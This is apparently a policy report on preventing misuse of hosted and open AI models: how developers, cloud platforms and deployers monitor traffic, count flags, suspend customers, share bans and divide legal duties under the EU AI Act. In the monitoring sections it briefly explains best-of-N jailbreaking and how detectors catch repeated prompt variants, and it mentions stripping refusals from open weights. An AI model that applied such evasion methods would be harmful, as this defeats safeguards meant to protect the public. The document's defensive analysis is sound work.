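Some of Anthropic's conditions address theft. Members of its lowest tier must replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. A thief who steals a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. From 15 December 2026 the tier will stop accepting API keys and will require logins that resist phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into revealing a password. The higher tiers also limit the number of users, which leaves fewer people for a criminal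 to deceive or bribe.

These conditions depend partly on trust, because applicants themselves attest that they have the required security controls, and a careless company may sign without checking. A criminal who takes over an employee's computer may also be able to use that employee's access without stealing a key.

Approved customers who resell access are harder to stop, because they can pass every identity check. Anthropic forbids members to serve outsiders without permission and removes those who do, and its higher tiers admit only people on the team named in the application. The threat of removal may deter a firm whose business depends on the model, but a company set up to resell access has little to lose except the account. If a member starts selling access after approval, Anthropic can detect it only by checking how the member's account is used.

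## Monitoring use when the developer sees only part of it

Once a deployer has an account, a developer can judge how careful that deployer is mainly by watching how people use the model. Full monitoring would require knowing what people ask, which deployer's product they are using, and who they are, and usually no single company knows all three.

### Who can see what

The deployer knows the most about its end users because it may have their names, payment details and full history in the product. A developer that runs its own API receives their prompts and knows which account sent them. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

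OpenAI cannot tell one end user from another unless the deployer sends a *safety identifier*, a code that stays the same for each person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests making the code by hashing (scrambling) a username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. Identifiers are optional, and the least careful deployers are probably the least likely to send them.

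If a deployer buys access from a reseller, the developer may see only the reseller's account, with many deployers' requests mixed together. Some resellers pass on more information. Vercel, for example, lets deployers attach safety identifiers to requests sent through its gateway.

What the developer sees varies widely from one route to another.

| Route to the model | Who can check prompts and answers | What reaches the developer |
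|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI | All prompts and answers |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No prompts or answers |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, which runs the model there | Prompts and answers, with flagged content open to staff review |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | No prompts or answers |
| Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Google, and Anthropic through automated tools | Logged prompts and answers |
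| OpenAI's API with zero retention | Automated checks during the request, then only the deployer | Results of the automated checks |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs them | Nothing |

Models on the same platform can have different rules about who handles customer data. Microsoft promises that OpenAI cannot see the prompts customers send to OpenAI's models on Foundry, and Microsoft looks for abuse itself. But Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the Claude models there and processes the data.

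The rules for Google's platform are less clear. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to share their logs with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the data stays in Google's cloud. Both can be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs there.

What a developer can see can also change within months. Before June 2026, developers never saw the prompts that customers sent to their models on Bedrock, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). When Fable 5 arrived that month, AWS's *Data retention* required customers to let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic. Under the November version, AWS keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not share them with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore cannot compare a deployer on Bedrock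 with one on its own API unless AWS passes on what it finds.

### The Alilo bunny

In December 2025, a month after its report on Kumma, the PIRG Education Fund published findings about another toy, the Smart AI Bunny. Its maker, the Shenzhen company Alilo, sells products for children up to age six and advertised the bunny as using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reports that the bunny discussed what "kink" means and appeared to encourage exploring the subject.

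OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. It was investigating whether Alilo was using its API. Alilo did not reply to Harding's questions.

OpenAI's answer leaves several possibilities open. Alilo could have used an account in a contractor's name, bought access from a reseller, or bought it through Microsoft, where OpenAI cannot see the prompts. The advertisement could also have been wrong, and Futurism's *Toys With Emotions* says only that the bunny "purports" to use OpenAI's model. A missing domain is weak evidence either way, because API requests identify the sender by account key and need not come from the company's own web address.

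OpenAI could have narrowed the possibilities by buying a toy bunny, saying an unusual sentence to it and searching the API logs for that sentence. A match would have revealed the account. Without a match, the bunny might still have reached an OpenAI model through a route that leaves no prompts in those logs. OpenAI was able to suspend FoloToy within a day because it knew which customer to suspend.

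### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Misuse would be hard to find even if the developer could see every prompt. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector flags 99 percent of harmful requests and 0.1 percent of harmless ones, then in a million requests it flags about 10 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 percent of the flagged requests are harmful. When harmful requests are very rare, even a low rate of false alarms produces nearly all the flags, which statisticians call the *base-rate problem*.

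Catching the last 1 percent of harmful requests would hardly change this result. Reducing false alarms tenfold would help more, but even then only about 9 percent of flagged requests would be harmful.

The developer learns much more by counting flags for each deployer. A typical deployer with a million requests a day has about 1,010 flags a day. At a careless deployer with the same volume, where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the detector flags 990 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, or about 1,990 in total. The typical deployer's count varies by chance from day to day with a standard deviation of about 32, so the careless deployer's count is about 31 standard deviations higher, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

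Smaller deployers take longer to judge.

| Requests a day | Daily flags, typical deployer | Daily flags, careless deployer | Gap after one day | Gap after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,010 | 1,990 | 31 standard deviations | 169 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A month of data is enough to pick out even the smallest careless deployer in the table. This comparison requires only the number of flags, so the developer can make it without storing prompts.

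The calculation assumes that the detector has the same error rate for every deployer, which is unlikely. A security firm's legitimate work may look like hacking. If the detector flags 0.2 percent of the firm's harmless requests, the firm will have about 2,010 flags a day, slightly more than the careless deployer. Reading a sample of the flagged requests would distinguish the two. In a sample of 20 from each, a reviewer should find about ten harmful requests at the careless deployer and probably none at the security firm.

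A developer can also compare an account's current activity with its past activity. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes an alert for accounts that use AI models in a way that is unusual for them, which may mean that a criminal has stolen the login. This method would miss a deployer that has been careless from the start.

Counting flags by deployer also misses an attacker who sends only a few harmful requests. Twenty extra flags would be too few to notice within the normal variation in a large deployer's count, but they would stand out if the developer counted flags for each end user, which safety identifiers make possible. A person who sends 100 requests, ten of them harmful, has about ten flags, while an innocent person who sends 100 has 0.1 on average.

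### Finding patterns without reading the prompts

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each version has a 0.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 78 percent. A system that detected the repetition and stopped the attacker after 20 versions would cut that chance to under 10 percent.

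For this reason, Anthropic normally requires customers of its strongest models to accept 30 days of data retention. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, and by November it covered three versions each of Fable and Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

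Many businesses do not want a supplier to keep their prompts. Under OpenAI's Zero Data Retention option, the company keeps no prompts or answers from approved API customers after processing a request. One exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which US law requires OpenAI to report. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that these checks evaluated each interaction separately. Customers with zero retention are responsible for making their own users follow OpenAI's rules, so the arrangement relies heavily on how careful those customers are.

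In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without showing the content to its staff. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the kind of case OpenAI has in mind, in which each request looks like ordinary research but the requests together suggest a cyberattack.

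Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The following month, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of their traffic. Flags go directly to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

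That works well for a bank whose login a criminal has stolen, because the bank wants to know and will act. But a deployer that ignores misuse by its own users will probably ignore flags about it too. OpenAI's design handles such a deployer better because OpenAI also receives a signal. Anthropic reduces the problem in another way. Until the new system is available, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications, which outsiders usually cannot reach. Anthropic also still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic.

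Google Cloud uses another method of finding patterns for a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Its software can turn prompts and answers into anonymised *shingles*, short overlapping pieces of text, and analyse patterns in them. Shingles make it easier to recognise near-copies of the same prompt, such as those used in best-of-N jailbreaking.

All these methods give the developer less evidence than the prompts would. A category and a severity rating may not be enough to distinguish the security firm from the careless deployer, so the developer has to rely on the customer's explanation.

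### From a warning to suspension

When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. It can also hold back answers to a single end user until it has run further checks, or block that user's identifier. OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

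A similar system covers hacking, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives deployers a reason to send user identifiers. If a deployer sends them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, but otherwise the whole organisation may lose access.

Cloud platforms usually contact a customer before suspending access. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says the company may email a customer for information and may suspend one that does not reply. Google Cloud may contact the customer, and can suspend access if the problem continues or the abuse is severe. Microsoft may ask a customer that is exempt from human review to turn review on, to reduce the risk of losing access later. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, and then to review the requests its classifiers flag.

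A developer could combine these measures into a graduated response to a weak deployer.

| What the developer finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Far more flags than at similar deployers | Ask for an explanation and review a sample of flagged requests |
| A few end users cause most of the flags | Block those users and require identifiers for everyone |
| The product itself causes the harm, as with an unsuitable toy | Set a deadline for repairs and apply a stricter filter until then |
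| The deployer does not answer or improve | Suspend its access |
| The deployer knowingly sells access to misusers, or people are in immediate danger | Suspend its access at once and investigate afterwards |

The developer can justify a stricter filter at a careless deployer than elsewhere. Blocking every flagged request at a typical deployer would stop about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one, compared with about one at the careless deployer in the calculation. That deployer receives 7,000 harmful requests over a seven-day warning period, and blocking the flagged ones would let about 70 through. The blocking would also refuse 0.1 percent of honest users' requests.

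If the harm is accidental, suspension should usually come last, because the developer loses its influence over a deployer that moves to another supplier. Suspension also harms end users who have done nothing wrong, such as patients at a clinic that depends on the product.

Some suspensions and blocks will be mistakes, so the deployer needs a way to appeal. OpenAI accepts appeals against suspensions, but says it cannot currently unblock an individual safety identifier. A deployer that discovers a mistake could presumably give the user a new identifier, but an irresponsible deployer could do the same for someone who really did misuse the model.

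### Bans that apply everywhere

A ban at one deployer does little if the user can go to the next. In the example of 100 deployers, an attacker who needs one success and tries each of the 99 careful ones once succeeds about 63 percent of the time. Suppose each refusal now has a 50 percent chance of leading to a ban at every deployer. Each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 0.99 × 0.5 = 49.5 percent chance of leaving the attacker free to try again. The total chance of success is then about

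0.01 / (1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.02

or 2 percent. The attacker makes only about two attempts on average before succeeding or being shut out.

Shared bans cannot help if the first attempt succeeds. An attacker who starts at the careless deployer, which fulfils 80 percent of harmful requests, still succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. An attacker who does not know which deployer is careless, and tries the 100 deployers in random order, succeeds about 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent without bans. Shared bans therefore make information about careless deployers much more useful to attackers.

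Bans that apply everywhere can also hurt innocent people. If 0.1 percent of harmless requests lead to a refusal and half of refusals lead to a ban, a person who makes 100 harmless requests has about a 5 percent chance of losing access everywhere. A better rule would ban users only after their third refusal. The attacker's chance of success at the careful deployers would still be only about 3 percent, but fewer than 1 in 6,000 innocent people would lose access. The real share of innocent people banned would be higher, because a nurse or a security researcher may set off the same false alarm repeatedly.

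Safety identifiers are not yet a reliable basis for such bans. Each deployer creates its own, so one person who uses three products may look like three people to OpenAI. A developer also cannot recognise a banned user in cloud platform traffic it never sees. Private Safety Processing does send signals from a customer's systems to OpenAI, but to share bans, competing developers would need a common way to identify people and would have to trust one another's decisions.

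A banned attacker can also come back under a new identity. Each identity gives the attacker about two more attempts, so 50 identities restore the original 63 percent chance of success. An attacker can easily get 50 email addresses. Most people may be unable to get 50 bank cards or identity documents, but an organised group with stolen documents could. OpenAI tells deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts and suggests requiring a login, credit card or ID card, but the least careful deployer is the most likely to ignore this advice.

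### Privacy and commercial secrecy

People put medical problems, legal disputes and unpublished work into their prompts. If reviewers read every flagged request in the earlier calculation, about 99 percent of what they read would be harmless. They could avoid reading most of these harmless requests by counting flags first and reading samples only from deployers with unusually high counts. At a deployer like the careless one, about half the flagged requests would be harmful. Somebody could still steal the stored prompts, which is a good reason to delete them after a fixed period.

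Companies also need to protect trade secrets and keep promises to their clients. InfoQ reported that Bedrock's guarantee that prompts stay within AWS had helped it pass buyers' legal and security reviews. Another InfoQ report (2026) quotes a Reddit user whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models on Microsoft Foundry because of how the service handles data. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Anthropic says that many of the companies it consulted, especially in regulated industries, found its retention rule difficult to accept. It developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers.

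Letting a customer keep its own logs answers much of this objection. Exempting even a normally careful customer from monitoring would be riskier. For customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, Google Cloud does not by default log prompts for abuse monitoring of its ordinary models. Many of these customers probably have good security, but passwords can be stolen from careful companies. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise logins, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

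### Misuse that moves out of sight

Misusers who know that a service monitors them can switch to downloaded weights, which the developer cannot monitor. A cloud platform can monitor the open models it hosts, but it may monitor them less closely than closed ones. AWS keeps flagged requests to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but exempts gpt-oss. The exemption makes little difference to security if misusers can easily run the model elsewhere, but without it, casual misusers might have stayed on the platform and been easier to detect.

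Such moves also make a developer's statistics misleading. Suppose harmful requests on monitored services fall from 1,000 to 400 a month after stricter enforcement, but 300 of the missing 600 continue on open models. The developer sees a fall of 60 percent, but monitoring has prevented 300 requests a month, a fall of 30 percent. To measure the real fall, investigators would need evidence that does not depend on who hosted the model, such as fraud reports from banks or malware samples from victims' computers.

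## Which duties belong to developers, distributors and deployers

A law can require companies to take precautions they would not take by choice. How much it raises the lowest level of care depends on which companies it requires to act, because a safeguard that is easy for one company may be nearly impossible for another.

Suppose 1,000 companies build products on one hosted model. The developer could build a filter for malware requests for $2 million. If each deployer had to build its own for $50,000, the total would be $50 million, and the least careful deployers would build poor filters. Protecting children, however, would cost less if deployers did it. If 20 of them make children's products, each might add a child-safe setting for $5,000, or $100,000 in all. The developer cannot tell which conversations involve children, so it would have to check the age of every end user. At 50 cents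 each for 10 million people, that would cost $5 million.

The party that can most easily carry out a duty is usually the one that already has the relevant control or information. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues on similar grounds that each rule should target whoever controls a particular decision. Under its proposal, a government could block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time.

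A duty also has to fall on somebody who will obey it. Requiring fraudsters to filter their own requests would achieve almost nothing, because they would ignore the requirement.

### Three options for modified models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines the duties of deployers who fine-tune or otherwise modify another organisation's model. It does not cover deployers who use a model as supplied.

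Modifying a model can remove safeguards the law required of its developer, such as a refusal to discuss chemical weapons. It can also make the model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Many people can therefore afford it. Hugging Face reportedly hosts more than 900,000 models, many of which appear to be modified versions of others.

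A government could regulate these deployers directly, for example by requiring them to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified version and report incidents. The regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the developer. But it would have to supervise thousands of organisations, many of which know too little about the underlying model to judge the effects of their changes.

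The law could instead require the developer to limit the risks of modification. The developer might have to test what happens when others fine-tune its model, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, watch for forbidden training data, and leave a safety margin for changes it cannot foresee. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several developers already do. However, a developer that fears penalties may forbid useful modifications or store customers' data for longer than necessary. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Many of these measures are impractical for models with open weights.

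A government could also rely on liability law and voluntary guidance instead of passing new rules. Courts can deal with harms that nobody foresaw, and they penalise only harm that has happened. But a victim may be unable to prove which company was careless or that its carelessness caused the harm, and a deployer with few resources may ignore the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance in any case, and include the risks of modification in any regulation of developers. They recommend that governments then monitor harm from modified models and add duties for some deployers if the other measures prove insufficient.

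One possible scheme would cover a deployer only if the original model was already regulated. The deployer must also have knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or have had another reason to think its changes created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large gain in the model's ability at dangerous tasks. It would then have to register and show either that its changes did not raise the risk too far or that it had put effective protections in place.

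The test based on altered safeguards suits the problem well because it depends on what a deployer did rather than its size. A hostile deployer would not register, but a regulator could penalise that failure without first proving that the model had harmed anyone.

Waiting for evidence is harder to defend. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, and suggest that it may be difficult to prove that a modification led to the harm. Regulators could therefore wait a long time for evidence of harms that were already happening. They could still correct that mistake later if the harm were fraud, but the first clear case of a biological attack might be a catastrophe.

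The proposal would also not cover some ordinary carelessness. FoloToy produced an unsuitable teddy bear without retraining GPT-4o or removing its refusals. Unless the toymaker had reason to think its own changes created an unacceptable risk, the bear would still be left to product-safety law and the developer's contract.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Rules for deployers can affect how much care the developer takes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the deployer decides how much safety to add. The developer and deployer share the revenue from the finished product.

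In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose each unit of safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the two companies share equally. If the developer supplies safety *x* and the deployer raises it to *y*, their payoffs are

developer: 0.5*y* − 0.25*x*²

deployer: 0.5*y* − 0.25(*y* − *x*)²

Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. Without rules, the deployer adds exactly 1 unit however much the developer has added, because further safety would cost more than the 0.5 per unit it earns. The developer stops at 1 for the same reason. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 1 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

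Now suppose the law requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 1.8 and puts that duty on the deployer alone. The product was already safer than that, but the developer can now supply no safety and leave the deployer to do all the work. The deployer's share of the revenue is 0.9 and its costs are 0.25 × 1.8² = 0.81, so it still earns 0.09 and stays in business. The developer earns 0.9, up from 0.75, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

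Laufer and colleagues call this *backfiring*. In this example, any floor between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the deployer has the same effect. With a floor below 1.5, the developer earns more by continuing to supply 1.

The payoff formulas also give the results of other rules.

| Minimum safety required | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
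| None | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.8 from the deployer | 0 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2.4 from the deployer | 0.21 | 2.4 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 1.2 from the developer | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 from the developer and 2.4 from the deployer | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A strict minimum standard for the deployer alone raises safety but takes away the deployer's entire gain. Minimum standards for both companies raise safety to the same level, and each company earns 0.84, more than it did without rules.

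The companies could not easily reach that result through an informal agreement. Once the developer had supplied 1.2 units, the deployer could earn 0.85 instead of 0.84 by adding only 1 unit, not the promised 1.2. The developer would then earn 0.74, less than if it had never agreed. Regulation makes both promises credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the deployer backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. In their own example, where both companies face the same cost coefficient, the range of floors that backfire narrows as the deployer's share of the revenue grows. They also simulate one developer supplying three deployers, with separate scores for safety and performance. A floor on the deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three products, while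 floors on both the developer and the deployers avoided this.

The largest omission is hostile deployers. In the model, a deployer can add safety or leave it unchanged but cannot remove it, and every company obeys the law. A fraudster who downloads an AI model's weights and removes its refusals breaks both assumptions. The result therefore applies to accidents at law-abiding companies and has little bearing on deliberate misuse.

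The model also assumes that a deployer can replace whatever the developer leaves out. That is plausible for a filter on a chatbot's answers, but a deployer cannot retrain a hosted AI model to remove its dangerous knowledge. If developers neglected work that only they can do, the loss could be greater than in the model. It also assumes that the deployer has only one supplier. In practice, a developer that cut its safety work to zero might lose customers to a rival, which would make backfiring less likely.

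The game fits open-weight models poorly because their developers often earn nothing from deployers. In the game, a developer with no share of the revenue would never do safety work. DeepSeek and OpenAI both train refusals into their open models, so reputation, law or concern about harm must also influence them.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already divides duties along the supply chain, though it uses some terms differently from this report. A *provider* develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. Under these definitions, FoloToy would be the provider of the AI system in its bear, and a nursery that bought the bear would be a deployer.

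The Act's strictest rules for products cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products.

| Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it, with some exemptions for open models |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft |
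| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight and assess the system before sale |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs |

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants would take on these duties.

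The test for models is less strict. Under the Act, people can turn one general-purpose model into another by modifying it, but Williams and colleagues noted in early 2025 that it was unclear when this would make someone a provider. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with an indicative threshold, under which the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly anyone will reach that level, because fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Someone can remove a model's refusals with far less computing power than the threshold, so a test based on altered safeguards would be a better way to identify the most dangerous deployers.

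The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for uses such as hiring, originally due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

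For now, the EU places more enforceable duties on the developers of models than on companies that build high-risk products with them. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a minimum safety standard for the developer alone raises safety. The game is only loosely comparable to the EU's rules, though, because the rules for models cover only some of the harms that a carelessly built product can cause.

It is also uncertain how much the later rules will affect toys. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. A toymaker could argue that a bear's conversation fits neither part of the definition, while a regulator could cite the advice about knives and pills as evidence that its failure endangers people.

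A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 and gives providers and deployers different duties. A provider may not offer a system that is intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material, so accidental output does not count.

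Under this rule, a company like xAI could not defend a service like Grok by blaming users for requesting the images. The provider's duty has limits. Its safeguards must anticipate attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", and what it must correct afterwards depends partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open-source. A developer of open weights therefore has to prepare for careless deployers and casual misusers, but not fully for someone who retrains the model, who may still face criminal prosecution.

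The Omnibus also divides supervision. The EU's AI Office oversees general-purpose models and most systems built by the same company or group as the model. National authorities supervise most other deployers. If a product has a weak filter and the model behind it has a gap, each regulator may notice only one of the two flaws. The AI Office has up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request about a system it supervises. A toy could be on sale for the whole Christmas season in that time.

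### Hosting sites, cloud platforms and chips

Distributors are fewer and easier to find than deployers, so rules could be easier to enforce through them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. How much a distributor can do depends on what it provides.

A site that hosts model files can check what it publishes. It could require documentation, and it could refuse versions that their publishers advertise as free of safeguards or keep them out of search results. Like takedowns, these measures would mainly slow casual misusers, but they would cost a large site far less than regulators would spend looking for everyone who had downloaded the files.

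The EU has not clearly defined the role of sites that host model weights. The AI Act covers importers and distributors of AI systems, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, so it can apply to a shop that sells a high-risk product. But weights alone are a model, not a complete system, so a site that only hosts them may have none of a distributor's duties. Williams and colleagues leave the regulation of hosting sites to later research.

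A cloud platform has more control. If it runs the model itself, it can filter requests and suspend customers. If it only rents out the machines, it may not see the prompts, but it knows who is paying and how much computing power they use. This matters more for large models, because most people would have to rent a server to run one. Even at half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, while a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Identity checks at cloud platforms could therefore hinder misuse of the most capable open models, but not of small ones that are good enough for spam.

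Further up the supply chain, restricting chip sales can limit who trains large models and who can serve them to many users. But a chip seller cannot tell how carefully a customer will deploy a model, and the restrictions don't affect people who already have suitable hardware.

American experience with China also shows how buyers can get around export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open models. Developers can partly make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced AI chips and also avoids the controls by using cloud services. Chip controls therefore leave a gap if they don't cover rented computing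 power.

In January 2026 the US government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, while Congress grew more interested in restricting remote access to advanced computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that these developments sent mixed signals about US goals.

### Export controls on models

Governments can also apply export controls to the models themselves. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

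The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models applied to the servers on which they ran, where access could be blocked. It required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, even inside the United States. The order was highly effective at stopping access but very poor at distinguishing between users, because nationality does not show how careful a deployer is. It would have allowed access to an American fraudster but denied it to a foreign hospital that had no licence.

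With open weights, the corresponding point of control comes before publication. A government could require a licence to release them, but the developer would then have to know who was downloading the model. An article in Just Security objects that such checks would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. If the licence covers publication to anyone, the point about open access is stronger than the point about misuse, because the restriction would keep the weights from domestic misusers as well as from careful domestic users.

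An American licence cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights. The US government could instead restrict the American companies that use them, for example by barring Chinese models from federal contract work.

A ban of this kind can be enforced because contractors could lose federal contracts, and concerns about hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier may justify it. But it would do little about the least careful deployer, since fraudsters do not need federal contracts. Even among contractors, one that tested a Chinese model thoroughly and ran it behind strict filters would have to stop, while one that ran an American model with no filters could continue.

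MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that Chinese models should face the same mandatory safety tests as any others. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes bans on open models but argues that openness should not exempt them from rules to reduce foreseeable risks. American regulators may struggle to make a Chinese developer carry out the tests. They could more easily require American cloud platforms to offer only models that have passed, whoever paid for the testing. This would raise the standard for deployers that buy hosted access, but not for those that download the weights.

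### Small firms, foreign deployers and lost openness

Small firms find fixed costs harder to bear. A €100,000 safety assessment would take 10 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns €1 million and 0.01 percent at one that earns €1 billion. Williams and colleagues warn that small firms may leave the market, or may ignore the rules because they expect nobody to check. Departures would reduce competition, and ignoring the rules would leave careless firms as careless as before.

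The EU has responded by reducing the burden. The Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified quality-management process that was previously open only to the smallest. It also softens the duty to train staff in AI. Companies must support this training but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Exempting small firms is easiest to justify for accidents, because a product with few users can usually do only limited harm. It is riskier for misuse, because people seeking to misuse a model could move to the least careful exempt deployer. A better exemption would spare small firms paperwork and separate testing but still require them to keep the developer's standard filters on, which would be very little burden for a hosted model.

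Rules are also harder to enforce against foreign deployers. The AI Act covers companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output within it, but a regulator has most power over companies with customers, staff or assets in its territory. It cannot fine the owner of an exposed Ollama server if nobody can identify them. Strict rules at home may also encourage some companies to move, although a jurisdiction with a large market can discourage this by requiring companies to comply if they want to sell there.

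A few large companies account for much of the supply, which again favours placing duties on developers and distributors. But the same companies may gain from strict rules. Mishcon de Reya (2026), a law firm, considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns about open models credible, but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. Anthropic has proposed mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips, both of which might burden its rivals more than Anthropic itself.

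Losing open models would mainly hurt people who had not been careless. Another article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model, and that many cannot depend entirely on closed ones. They adapt open models to local languages and laws. The article predicts that ending American open releases would push these users to Chinese models without slowing China's progress. If so, American regulators would also have less influence over the safeguards in the models people use.

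This objection is much stronger against a ban on open releases than against a duty to test them. A test delays only some models and blocks even fewer, whereas a ban removes even those that add no meaningful risk. The objection is also weaker when no comparable model is available, as is the argument that blocked misusers will move elsewhere.

In the United States, a licensing system would also raise constitutional questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. These might mean clear criteria, a deadline for each decision and prompt court review. Such protections would make it harder for officials to block a model out of dislike for its developer, and would give small developers some way to challenge a refusal.
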